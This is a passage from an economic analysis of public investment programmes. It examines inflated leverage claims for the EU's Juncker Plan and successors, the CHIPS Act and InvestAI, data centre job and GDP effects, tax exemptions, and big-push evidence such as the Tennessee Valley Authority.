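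In another case, the EIB and EIF invested in some of the same private equity funds through three separate deals. They put in €194 million and reported €4.9 billion of investment, a ratio of 25. After removing the double counting and the funds that EFSI had not supported, the auditors found €1 billion, a ratio of 5. The EIB and EIF said they had since corrected for the overlap.

### How the Commission and the EIB replied

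In 2019, the Commission and the EIB argued that their figure was neither too high nor too low because it was a best estimate of expected investment, which they would revise as projects finished. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No. 07/2025* (2025) attributes most of the later disagreement to this method. The Commission counts investment it expects under signed contracts, while the auditors count only financing that has reached businesses. The Commission also said that when several EU programmes backed the same loans, it was difficult to work out how much investment each had brought in. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations at least in part.

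This is a reasonable defence of an estimate made when a contract is signed, but it doesn't justify presenting it as something that has already happened. Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan* (2019) quotes a July 2018 press release in which the Commission and the EIB said the plan "has mobilised €335 billion in additional investment". Yet they told the auditors that nobody could conclusively prove cause and effect.

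### Investment that would have happened anyway

The corrected €372 billion may still include a lot of investment that would have happened without EFSI, because EFSI's method counts a project's full cost even if the fund only made the project larger.

The leverage ratio can be adjusted for this:

additional investment per public euro = leverage ratio × (1 − share that would have happened anyway)

| Share that would have happened anyway | Additional investment (€ billion) | Per euro of the €33.5 billion |
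|---|---|---|
| 0% | 372 | 11.1 |
| 20% | 298 | 8.9 |
| 31% | 257 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 186 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 112 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 37 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The auditors concluded that the EIB and the Commission had not sufficiently demonstrated additionality, but they did not measure the share. Two evaluations in 2018 recommended a more rigorous study, which the Commission had not carried out by the end of 2024. It said the necessary data did not exist in time.

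The 31% row comes from a survey in the 2019 audit. Of 86 borrowers and financial intermediaries in EFSI's infrastructure and innovation programme, 27 said they could have financed their whole project from other sources. Most of them had chosen the EIB because it was cheaper. The EIB's president, Werner Hoyer, doubted such answers, suggesting that borrowers become overconfident once they have their loan. The EIB's own survey, which also relied on what borrowers said, had found a share of about 33%.

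The survey counts projects, not euros, so it can't establish how much investment would have happened anyway. It also treats partial effects as complete ones, because some of the other 59 respondents would have built a smaller project or built it later. If those 59 would have invested half as much on average without EFSI, and all the projects were the same size, 66% of the investment would have happened anyway. Each public euro would then have added €3.80.

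The EIB judged additionality mainly by risk. A loan normally qualified if its expected loss was above 2%, and all equity investments qualified. With EFSI's help, the EIB took more risk, raising its high-risk financing from €4.5 billion in 2014 to €18 billion in 2017. But a risky project may have other willing backers. Representatives of one borrower, a gas company that had recently raised €0.9 billion from bonds, told the auditors that it could have found the money elsewhere. The EIB disagreed, saying that the project would not have gone ahead without EFSI.

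Companies can benefit from a guarantee without investing any more. One bank in southern Europe charged medium-sized firms 4.19% interest on EFSI-backed loans, compared with 5.54% on its usual loans to innovative companies. Savings like these shouldn't be counted as new investment.

EFSI also partly replaced an EU programme that financed transport and energy networks, as the Commission acknowledged. If some EFSI projects would otherwise have received loans from that programme, the investment in them was not additional.

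### Evidence from firms

A better test compares firms that received support with similar firms that did not. In a 2019 study, EIF economists did this for loan guarantees from EU programmes that preceded EFSI. Firms with guaranteed loans later grew faster in assets, sales and employment than comparable firms without them.

The study supports the claim that guarantees help small firms borrow and grow, but it is weaker evidence about EFSI's total effect. Banks choose which firms get guaranteed loans, and they may pick promising ones for reasons the data don't record. A supported firm may also grow by taking customers from a competitor, which then invests less. The results for small businesses are also weak evidence about large infrastructure projects, whose owners can often borrow elsewhere.

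The EIB also used an economic model to estimate that EFSI would raise the EU's GDP by 1.9% and add 1.8 million jobs by 2022. A model like this takes the amount of investment as an input, so it can't show whether EFSI caused that investment. If the amount is too high, the GDP and job estimates will be too high as well.

### InvestEU makes one correction easier

The EU replaced EFSI with a similar guarantee programme, InvestEU, for 2021 to 2027. The Commission originally expected €38 billion of guarantees to produce €650 billion of investment, a ratio of 17. The EU approved a €26.2 billion guarantee with a target of about €372 billion, a ratio of 14.

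According to *How InvestEU Undermines The Just Transition*, a report by the campaign group Counter Balance, the Commission credits InvestEU with nearly €300 billion of investment over four years, but this is an estimate and only a fraction of the investment has happened. A legislative text published by EU Monitor cites an interim evaluation that found the programme well on track. Both could be right, because a programme can sign contracts on schedule long before businesses spend the money. The Commission now discloses how much InvestEU financing partners have signed but not paid out, so outsiders can correct for the kind of error that was largest in EFSI's total, but they still can't tell how much of the investment is additional.

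### How long grants take to become projects

The gap between awards and payments can be even wider for grants. The EU's Innovation Fund uses money from the sale of carbon allowances to support large projects that reduce emissions with new technology. The European Court of Auditors' *Innovation Fund* (2026) found that the fund had awarded €11.6 billion under signed agreements by June 2025 but had paid only €332 million, or 2.9% of that amount.

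Most of that gap is deliberate. The fund starts paying when a developer has secured its financing and is ready to build. It pays up to 40% of the grant before the project has proved that it reduces emissions, and the rest only after checking the results. If every project had kept to its original schedule, the fund would have paid €2.1 billion, or 18% of the awards. Delays and cancellations reduced that share to 2.9%.

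| Status of the 228 selected projects, June 2025 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Withdrew before signing an agreement | 20 |
| Ended after signing | 20 |
| Still preparing to secure financing | 143 |
| Under construction | 29 |
| Operating | 16 |

The share of cancelled projects, about 18%, will probably rise. Of the 143 projects still in preparation, 47 had missed their deadline for securing finance, and 14 of those were within six months of the four-year legal limit. Since 2023, the Commission has assumed in planning the fund's budget that 10% of selected projects will end early. By June 2025, almost 10% of signed projects had already ended, nearly all before construction.

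The European Commission (2026) replied that the fund was at an early stage and that most projects were still on track. It blamed delays and cancellations on inflation, the war in Ukraine and uncertain demand for new products, and said that most of the affected projects had not had technical problems. That makes the fund's record more relevant to AI data centres, which use proven technology but also need customers, equipment and finance.

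A project may still go ahead after its grant is cancelled. One hydrogen producer gave up €230 million from the Innovation Fund because it had obtained €245 million on more flexible terms from a national programme, also financed by the EU. If the national programme counted the whole project as investment it had brought in, it would be taking credit for a project that the Innovation Fund had already been willing to support.

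### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In February 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the EU would add €50 billion. Like Stargate's $500 billion, the total was announced before the money was spent.

InvestAI's leverage ratio is 4, much lower than EFSI's, but the ratio matters less than the share of investment that would not have happened without the programme. The investors announced their pledges on the same day as the EU's contribution, so they had probably planned some of the spending already. If they would have invested half of the €150 billion anyway, the programme would add €125 billion, including €50 billion of public money, or €2.50 per public euro.

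Even that assumes all of the EU's €50 billion is new. The Commission said the first public money would come from existing programmes, including InvestEU and the EU's research budget. Some of it might have gone to AI anyway, and the rest would have paid for something else.

The plan includes €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Public money would cover up to about a third of the capital cost, with the EU and national governments each paying roughly half of that. The ratio of total investment to public money is therefore about 3 if you count all the public money, but about 6 if you count only the EU's share.

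Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so €20 billion would pay for roughly 0.8 GW. In the Europe 2031 scenario, Europe would need 56 GW to reach 15% of the world's compute.

By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The EU planned to support only a few of them, and no gigafactory had yet received a grant. These expressions of interest resemble early requests in a grid queue. Signed agreements, secured power connections and chip orders would be better evidence of how much compute the programme will produce.

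### The CHIPS Act and the missing tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories in the United States. By early 2025, the US Commerce Department was linking its policies to about $450 billion of announced private investment, or about $11.50 for each public dollar.

This ratio leaves out a large part of the public cost. The act also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. TSMC, for example, agreed to invest about $65 billion in Arizona and received a $6.6 billion grant, a ratio of 9.8 for the grant alone. If all of the investment qualified for a 25% credit, the credit would add about $16 billion in public money and the ratio would fall to about 2.8. State and local tax breaks would lower it further.

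The timing again makes the additional share hard to judge. TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in 2020, two years before the act, but it expected government support, so the earlier date doesn't prove that it would have built the factory without any. Intel and Samsung also announced large American factories while Congress was still debating the subsidies.

Construction data offer some evidence that the CHIPS Act brought in private investment. American spending on building computer and electronics factories rose several-fold between 2021 and 2024, so companies were building factories as well as announcing them. But chip shortages during the pandemic, fears about Taiwan's security and growing demand for AI chips would also have encouraged them to build. Measuring the act's share of the increase requires an estimate of what companies would have spent without it.

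In March 2025, TSMC said it would invest another $100 billion in the United States, without a new grant. That raised its planned total to $165 billion, or 25 times the original $6.6 billion grant. President Trump credited the threat of tariffs for the new investment, while supporters of the act could argue that the first factories made the later ones possible, and the ratio can't show which explanation is right.

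A public award does not guarantee that a factory will be finished on schedule. In 2024 Intel won $7.9 billion for projects in several states, including a site in Ohio that it had planned to open in 2025. In early 2025 it delayed the first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the award, and the government agreed to exchange the remaining $5.7 billion, along with money from another programme, for about 10% of the company. Taxpayers may recover some of that money if Intel's shares rise, so counting the whole award as a cost would overstate the programme's expense.

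## Effects of data centre investment on output and jobs

Economists estimate how much data centre investment adds to output and employment using input–output models, national accounts, and comparisons between places that gained data centres and places that did not. A leverage ratio doesn't measure these effects.

### Three methods and their assumptions

An input–output model uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. An analyst enters the cost of a project, and the model traces the money from the builder to its suppliers and to their suppliers. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes how these models divide the resulting jobs into direct jobs in building and running the data centre, indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs that come from workers spending their wages. A Type I multiplier covers direct and indirect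 effects, and a Type II multiplier also includes induced effects.

National accounts record what a country produces, including how much spending on data centres counted towards GDP. Economists need a model of the whole economy to estimate what GDP would have been without that spending.

Causal studies compare employment in places that gained data centres with employment in similar places that didn't. They measure what happened to local jobs, but they can miss effects elsewhere in the country.

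| Method | Idle workers | Imports | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input–output model | Assumes enough idle workers to fill every new job | Depends on the share the analyst enters | Assumes the workers and suppliers would have produced nothing else |
| National accounts | No assumption | Subtracts them from GDP, but not from investment | No comparison |
| Comparison of places | No assumption, since losses at other local employers lower the result | Leaves them out, since they create no local jobs | Assumes that similar places show it |

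The assumption about idle workers matters most for input–output models. Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that these models estimate gross effects. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data centre, the model counts a new job, even if the hospital never finds a replacement.

### An input–output example

Take an invented data centre with 100 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's estimated costs, it needs $2.6 billion of servers and networks and $1.2 billion of buildings and other works, or $3.8 billion in total. Suppose that for every dollar of sales, businesses spend 30 cents at suppliers and their workers spend 20 cents of their wages. Each round of spending is then half the size of the one before:

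total sales = project spending ÷ (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) = $3.8 billion ÷ 0.5 = $7.6 billion

Real models do this for hundreds of industries at once. They solve x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d is the project's spending in each industry, A is the table of purchases, I is the identity matrix and x is the total sales of each industry.

If $1 million of sales supports three people for a year, the project creates 22,800 job-years. This assumes that every server is American-made. If companies instead import 90% of the servers and networks and 10% of the building materials and services, domestic spending falls to $1.34 billion ($0.26 billion on servers and networks plus $1.08 billion on building materials and services), and the project creates 8,040 job-years, 65% fewer.

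These jobs are also temporary. If construction takes two years, 8,040 job-years is about 4,000 jobs during that time, or 400 when averaged over a building life of 20 years. Replacing the servers every six years adds about 230 on average, and if the site has 50 permanent staff who support another 100 jobs elsewhere, the total is about 780. A press release that left out imports and how long the jobs last could truthfully describe the same project as creating almost 23,000 jobs. The 780 is also a gross figure, and if half the workers would otherwise have had other jobs, the net gain is 390.

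Estimates of permanent jobs can vary widely. *Data Centers* (2026) cites a study that two companies, one of them a data centre operator, commissioned from the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation. The study estimated that a 100 MW AI data centre in Brazil would generate about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. The permanent figure is about 12 times the 150 in the example above. Few of these permanent workers would work at the site itself, so the estimate needs detailed evidence about who they are.

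### Why PwC and Virginia's auditor disagree

The best-known American estimate is PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition, commissioned. It uses an input–output model and finds that the industry supported 5.5 million jobs in 2024.

| PwC estimate, United States | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 1,004,780 | 1,005,080 |
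| Other jobs supported by operations | 2,609,390 | 2,778,900 |
| Other jobs supported by capital spending | 1,100,110 | 1,711,120 |
| Total | 4,714,280 | 5,495,100 |
| Jobs multiplier | 4.7 | 5.5 |

PwC's multiplier of 5.5 compares a total that includes temporary construction jobs with the number of permanent staff, so it rises in a construction boom and falls when building stops. In 2024, the industry added only 300 direct jobs, while the total rose by about 780,000, mostly because companies spent more on construction and equipment. The multiplier therefore does not mean that a new data centre with 100 staff creates 550 jobs. For operations alone, PwC's multiplier is 3.8.

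PwC says its results show activity the industry supports, rather than activity it created. This distinction is easily lost when politicians quote the total. Applying a multiplier of 5.5 to every American industry would turn the country's roughly 160 million jobs into 880 million, because it would count workers in their own industry and again in the industries they supply.

PwC's direct count is also unusually broad, because it includes self-employed people and parts of other computing industries that provide similar services. Hicks puts employment in the official data processing and hosting industry at just over 500,000, about half of PwC's figure.

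Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an independent study by the state legislature's auditor, JLARC, estimates that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labour income and $9.1 billion in GDP to the state each year. PwC's estimate for Virginia in 2024 is 201,100 jobs, almost three times as many. This is partly because PwC covers a later year, when companies were building more, and counts jobs in Virginia that depend on data centres in other states. But PwC also credits the industry with 400,100 jobs in Florida, twice as many as in Virginia. Its estimates evidently depend more on the size of a state's economy than on how many data centres the state has, so they are a poor guide to what a new data centre would bring.

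JLARC attributes 59,000 of the 74,000 jobs to construction and 15,000 to operations. About 1,500 people work on a typical site during construction, and about 50 once it is running. Unofficial notes on the study, *Wiki/Primary documents*, put the number of direct data centre employees at 4,400, which implies a multiplier of 3.4 for operations. That is close to PwC's 3.8, so the two estimates differ mainly in how many people they count as working in the industry and how they treat construction.

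Virginia's figures also show how much of the money leaves the state. The Data Center Coalition cites JLARC's figure of $24 billion of data centre investment in the 2023 fiscal year. The industry's annual contribution to Virginia's GDP, including operations and workers' spending, is only 38% of that. The percentage is rough because the GDP figure is an annual average and investment was rising.

### Places that gained data centres

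Companies look for data centre sites with power, land and fibre-optic cables, and these sites are often in places that are growing anyway. Four recent studies of American counties try to separate the effect of data centres from that growth.

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compares counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) predicts where data centres went by combining the industry's growth abroad with historical features that made some counties more likely to attract them, such as distance to long-haul fibre. Growth in China, for example, has little to do with conditions in any one American county, so this prediction should not reflect local booms.

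In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared the locations of about 1,500 completed facilities with places where developers had announced projects and then cancelled them. Hicks compared quarterly employment in Texas's 254 counties as data centres opened.

| Study | Effect on employment |
|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | All jobs up 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term |
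| Alvarez and colleagues | All jobs up 3.9% by 2020 when data centre revenue is 2.7 times higher |
| Brookings | Data processing jobs up 56% over ten years, and roughly 100–200 jobs in a typical county |
| Hicks | 153 data processing jobs per data centre, not statistically significant, and 195 building jobs |

In a county with 100,000 jobs, Yue and Zeng's 3.5% would be 3,500 jobs, which is hard to explain with one data centre. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, an article about their research, says that rural sites often have fewer than 100 permanent workers. The economist Enrico Moretti found in 2010 that each new manufacturing job in an American city led to about 1.6 more in local services such as shops and restaurants, and each new skilled job in an industry that sells outside the city led to about 2.5. At 2.5 extra jobs per worker, a data centre with 100 workers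 would add 350 jobs in total, including the 100 at the site. Later research by Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland found smaller effects, typically 0.3 to 0.7 extra jobs for each direct one.

Some of the remaining jobs, roughly 3,000, could come from later data centres, since counties that attracted several within five years gained more. Others might have been created anyway. The Brookings study found that counties with data centres had been growing faster than others before the facilities arrived.

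Yue and Zeng's comparison of cities and rural areas is more informative than their average. Employment rose by 4.1% in metropolitan counties but hardly changed elsewhere, although rural unemployment fell slightly. They attribute the difference to cities already having the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, while a rural site brings them in from outside. The urban figure may be too high, because fast-growing cities are where it is hardest to know what would have happened without a data centre.

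Alvarez and colleagues' estimate has a similar weakness. One of their historical measures is each county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980. Counties with a large share might have grown quickly for many reasons other than data centres. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment fell from 3.9% to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on construction jobs almost disappeared. A revised version of the study replaces these measures with the locations of cheap cable routes and access points. Alvarez and colleagues report that the new measure doesn't predict how counties were growing before data centres spread, and that they still find employment gains.

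Places where projects were cancelled make a better comparison group, because developers had considered them suitable too. But there are only 52 cancelled projects, and some may have failed because the local economy was weakening. The results have also changed as the sample grew. Site Selection published an earlier version with about 770 facilities, and Bahar and Wright later revised their findings on employment, wages and home prices.

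Hicks concludes that data centres create no net jobs in Texas, but his estimate of 153 jobs has a wide margin of error and is also consistent with the 100 to 200 that Brookings found. He argues that gains in data processing may partly reflect relabelled telecommunications work, which would explain why he found no growth in the information sector as a whole. However, relabelling can't account for gains in both industries, and Bahar and Wright found that telecommunications employment also rose, by 43%, where large data centres opened. The increase was mainly around the big cloud companies' data centres.

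The two studies with the more cautious designs therefore suggest roughly 100 to 200 lasting jobs in a typical county, plus a temporary increase in building work. Moretti's multipliers would raise that to 260 to 700 jobs, and Bartik and Sotherland's to 130 to 340. Residents also pay some costs. Yue and Zeng found that electricity prices rose by about 5% in the areas where they could measure the effect, and Bahar and Wright found that home prices rose by 2% to 5% while wages did not change.

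### Why GDP has risen so little

Local studies can't show the national effect, because a data centre in Virginia might otherwise have gone to Ohio. Estimates for the whole country differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Reportify's *Most US Growth Now Rides on AI*. The figure compares growth in investment in computing equipment and software with growth in GDP, without subtracting imports. For example, if GDP grew by $100 billion and investment in servers grew by $92 billion, the servers would appear to account for 92% of growth. But if $69 billion of those servers were imported, American producers would have supplied only $23 billion of them.

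The reason lies in how statisticians calculate GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imported servers raise investment and imports by the same amount, so they leave GDP unchanged.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, asked the better question of how large the economy would be without the data centre boom. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He set the model to reproduce the economy's actual path, then changed data centre spending and solved it again. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. In the model, that extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

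Furman assumes that companies import 75% of what they buy, with import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. The extra spending on American production was therefore about 0.33% of GDP. The output multiplier was roughly 0.9 per dollar spent on American production, but only 0.23 per dollar of total spending, including imports.

A multiplier of 0.9 is in line with other research. In a 2019 review of studies of government purchases, the economist Valerie Ramey found that most estimated a multiplier between 0.6 and 1. In later work on infrastructure, she found that public investment usually raises output less in the short run than other public spending, because projects take years to plan and build. Its effect can be much larger over decades if the infrastructure makes the economy more productive. These findings concern public money, which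 governments must eventually raise through taxes, so they are only a rough check on estimates for private data centres. But they do not support claims that a dollar of construction soon adds several dollars to GDP.

The result depends heavily on the import share. With the same multiplier of 0.9, importing 50% of the equipment and construction would raise the effect to about 0.6% of GDP, and importing 90% would lower it to about 0.1%. Furman says trade data suggest that the true share could be higher than 75%.

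The boom also raised share prices, and shareholders spend more when their wealth rises. Including this effect, Furman estimates that AI has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points. Half of the gain therefore depends on share prices staying high. If the data centre boom ended and the share price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to the model.

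This estimate comes from one model and could be too low. In *What If?*, Furman warns that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated its equations using data from calm periods. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

### Crowding out and construction jobs

In Furman's simulation, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment. When the simulation includes the stock market, the Fed's main rate ends up about 0.35 percentage points higher. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, likewise argued that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment in other industries.

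The data are consistent with data centres crowding out other investment. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22%. But data centres probably did not cause all of the decline. Factory construction had just been through a boom, which the CHIPS Act encouraged, and offices were struggling before AI companies started competing for builders. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found more direct evidence in the rising prices of data centre inputs such as memory chips, which other buyers also have to pay.

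The boom's effect on jobs is easiest to see in construction. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that construction employment exposed to data centres has grown by 319,000 more jobs than the broader construction trend since 2022. The bank's June estimate was 212,000. In November 2026, specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs while total US employment fell by 6,000.

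Goldman's figure of 319,000 is based on the gap in employment between the exposed group and the rest of construction, so it is neither a count of people building data centres nor a net gain in jobs for the country. If an electrician moves from a warehouse project to a data centre, employment rises in the exposed group and falls in the rest of construction, which widens the gap even though total employment hasn't changed. Furman's estimate of the buildout's effect on unemployment, 0.1 percentage points, gives a sense of the net effect. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is 170,000 people, or roughly half of Goldman's figure. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure how many workers moved from other projects, because new workers can also come from outside the labour force, but the figures are consistent with a boom in which many builders left other work.

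### What tax exemptions buy

American states compete for data centres mainly with tax breaks. Virginia exempts data centre servers and other equipment from sales tax, which saved companies $928.6 million in 2023, according to the Henrico Citizen's account of JLARC's study. Most of that went to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Virginia Business gives a lower figure of $685 million for the 2023 fiscal year, possibly because it leaves out local sales taxes, and $1 billion for 2024. Brookings puts the cost at $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

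Dividing $928.6 million by JLARC's 74,000 jobs gives about $12,500 per job each year, assuming Virginia would have no data centres without the exemption. That would be low compared with the jobs' average pay of about $74,000.

Bartik reviewed the research in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives decide between 2% and 25% of the location or expansion decisions of the companies that receive them. The other companies would have made the same choice anyway. Such companies raise the exemption's cost per job, because the state gives up sales tax it would have collected from them and gains no additional jobs. The state loses no sales tax when the exemption does decide the location, since the company would otherwise have bought its servers for another state.

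| Share of activity due to the exemption | Jobs due to the exemption | Tax the state would have collected ($ million) | Lost tax per job each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,480 | 910 | $615,000 |
| 10% | 7,400 | 836 | $113,000 |
| 25% | 18,500 | 696 | $38,000 |
| 90% | 66,600 | 93 | $1,400 |

The last row is included because JLARC estimated in a 2019 review that 90% of the data centre investment that received the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Data centres may well respond to tax more than most businesses because they can serve customers from far away, they replace expensive equipment every few years, and many other states offer similar exemptions. But nobody can directly observe what the companies would have done without the exemption, and the choice between Bartik's range and JLARC's estimate changes the cost per job by a factor of at least 27.

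The lost tax equals the new workers' total pay if the exemption is responsible for about 14% of the activity. If the share is lower, Virginia loses more in tax than the workers earn. Bartik's range includes values above and below 14%. The calculation favours the exemption because it uses gross job numbers and most of the jobs are in construction, but it leaves out property taxes, which can be substantial. Property taxes go to the counties that host data centres, while much of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state. A county can therefore gain from a project on which Virginia as a whole loses money.

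Even a tax exemption that determines where every data centre is built may add little to US output and jobs, because a data centre that Virginia attracts would often have been built in another state anyway. Competition between the states may also lead both to offer larger exemptions at taxpayers' expense.

Bahar and Wright doubt that tax breaks matter much to the largest companies. In counties with data centres owned by the big cloud companies, incentives come to about 2% of construction investment, and the companies choose sites for their power, land and fibre. In counties where landlords build data centres and rent out the space, incentives come to 62%, so they are more likely to affect the choice of site. These rented data centres also bring the fewest jobs.

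## Long-run effects of large coordinated investment programmes

Each dollar of data centre construction spending that goes to domestic production seems to raise output by just under a dollar in the short run, but supporters of large investment programmes often have a longer-term benefit in mind. Their argument, which economists call the "big push", is that many investments that would fail alone can succeed if companies make them at the same time, and that the economy stays richer after the programme ends.

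### Why investments might need each other

Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, gave the example of a shoe factory that hires 20,000 underemployed farm workers. The workers earn more than before but spend little of their wages on shoes, so the factory can't sell everything it makes. If a million workers instead move into many industries that together make most of what they buy, they become each other's customers. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted one large trust to plan all these industries, because a single company would consider only its own profits.

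*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) shows when this argument holds. Suppose an economy has 100 workers for each product. A craft worker makes one unit, worth €1, and earns €1. A factory needs 20 workers just to operate, and each additional worker makes two units. It must pay each worker €1.50 because people dislike factory work.

- If only one factory opens, customers have €100 to spend on its product. It needs 70 workers to make 100 units, pays them €105 and loses €5.
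- If a factory opens in every industry, each employs 100 workers, who make 160 units worth €160. Wages cost €150, so each factory earns €10.

The big push depends on the higher wages, because workers spend them on other factories' products. If factories added to demand only through their profits, a factory that lost money would make the country poorer and the next factory less likely to succeed. Murphy and colleagues show that a big push is impossible in that case.

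This version of the argument applies to companies that depend on local customers, since a company that can easily sell worldwide doesn't have to wait for local incomes to rise.

### Two firms and a power line

Murphy and colleagues also describe a big push that works even in a fully open economy, because companies share the cost of infrastructure. Their example is a railway, but the same argument applies to a power line.

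Suppose a power line to an empty industrial area costs €100 million. A data centre and a steel mill would each make a profit of €70 million there before paying for the line. If only one of them comes and pays for the line itself, it loses €30 million. If both come and share the cost, they make a combined profit of €40 million.

This works only if the line has room for both companies and is too expensive for either to build alone. If the steel mill needed a second line, each company would still lose €30 million. If the data centre were expected to earn €120 million, its owner would pay for the line alone and no coordination would be needed. Murphy and colleagues mention a similar case, Colombia's coffee boom of the 1880s, when one industry needed enough transport to cover the fixed cost of railways.

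A line that is worth building may also go unbuilt if its owner has to charge every user the same price. Suppose the data centre would earn €90 million and the steel mill €40 million. Together they could afford the line, but the steel mill will pay at most €40 million, so a price that both will pay raises only €80 million. That is less than the line costs, so no private company builds it.

A subsidy for the line could solve that problem but wouldn't guarantee that the users come. If the government builds the line and only the data centre arrives, the project loses €30 million overall. If neither user arrives, it loses the full €100 million. Murphy and colleagues call such projects white elephants, and recommend that governments both support the infrastructure and coordinate the users' investments.

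Finally, the workers and materials must be worth less elsewhere. Rosenstein-Rodan assumed that about a quarter of the region's population was unemployed or underemployed, so new factories would take little from farms. He also discusses a London Underground line that makes a profit only because its builder owns the land along the route. That land gains value as people move in, but land in the districts they leave loses value, so part of the builder's gain comes at the expense of other landowners.

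### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The best evidence on a big push in a rich country comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest regions of the United States. The TVA built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal. At the peak in the early 1950s, federal subsidies were worth about 10% of the average household's income. In 1959, Congress made the TVA's power system pay for itself, and the subsidies fell sharply.

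Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, had an unusually good comparison group for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), because Congress had considered creating similar authorities elsewhere but political disputes stopped it. They compared the TVA's 163 counties with 828 counties in six of the proposed regions, and also with the rest of the South and the rest of the country. After adjusting for conditions in 1920 and 1930, they found that the TVA counties had been developing much like the others before 1940.

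From 1940 to 2000, manufacturing employment grew 5 to 6 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA counties, which adds up to roughly 40% over the period. Farm employment also rose at first, but that gain disappeared after the subsidies ended, while manufacturing kept growing faster for another four decades. Kline and Moretti attribute this to factories being more productive near other factories, for instance because workers learn from each other.

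However, these clustering gains were offset by losses in other counties, so they did not make the country richer. Kline and Moretti found that a 10% increase in the density of manufacturing workers raised demand for labour by 4% to 4.7%, whether the county had few factories or many. Suppose 1,000 workers move from a county with 100,000 manufacturing workers to one with 10,000. The smaller county's manufacturing workforce grows by 10%, which raises demand there by about 4.5%, or 450 workers. The larger county loses 1% of its workforce, so demand there falls by about 0.45%, which is also 450 workers.

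The infrastructure itself benefited the country, raising manufacturing productivity between 1940 and 1960 by about 9% in the region and about 0.3% nationally. Kline and Moretti put the benefits at $24 billion to $37 billion and the cost at $17 billion, so each public dollar returned between $1.40 and $2.10. That is a good return, but far below the ratios of 10 or more that governments often announce, which measure something else.

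The estimate of the national benefit depends on a model of how workers move between regions, because nobody can observe the United States without the TVA. The study also can't separate the effects of dams, roads and schools. Kline and Moretti cite the economist Carl Kitchens, who found that TVA electricity contracts did little for manufacturing, so cheap power alone may not explain the region's growth. Kline and Moretti's model also implies that the region will eventually return to where it would have been without the programme, whereas the gains from a true big push would be permanent.

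### Research for the war and the Moon

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in today's money. The work included radar and the mass production of penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared patenting before and after the war across pairs of a county and a technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. By 1970, the pairs with the most wartime funding were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the war. Later government research spending in the same places did not explain the gap, and new companies had moved in or started up there.

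Counties where wartime contractors had produced electronics patents also had about 90% more jobs in the related industries in 1980. But Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment data and could not tell how many of the jobs were new to the country and how many would otherwise have been in other counties.

Gross and Sampat have better evidence of a national gain in patents. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. Some of that gap may reflect the damage the Second World War did to Britain and France rather than the benefits of American research. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war.

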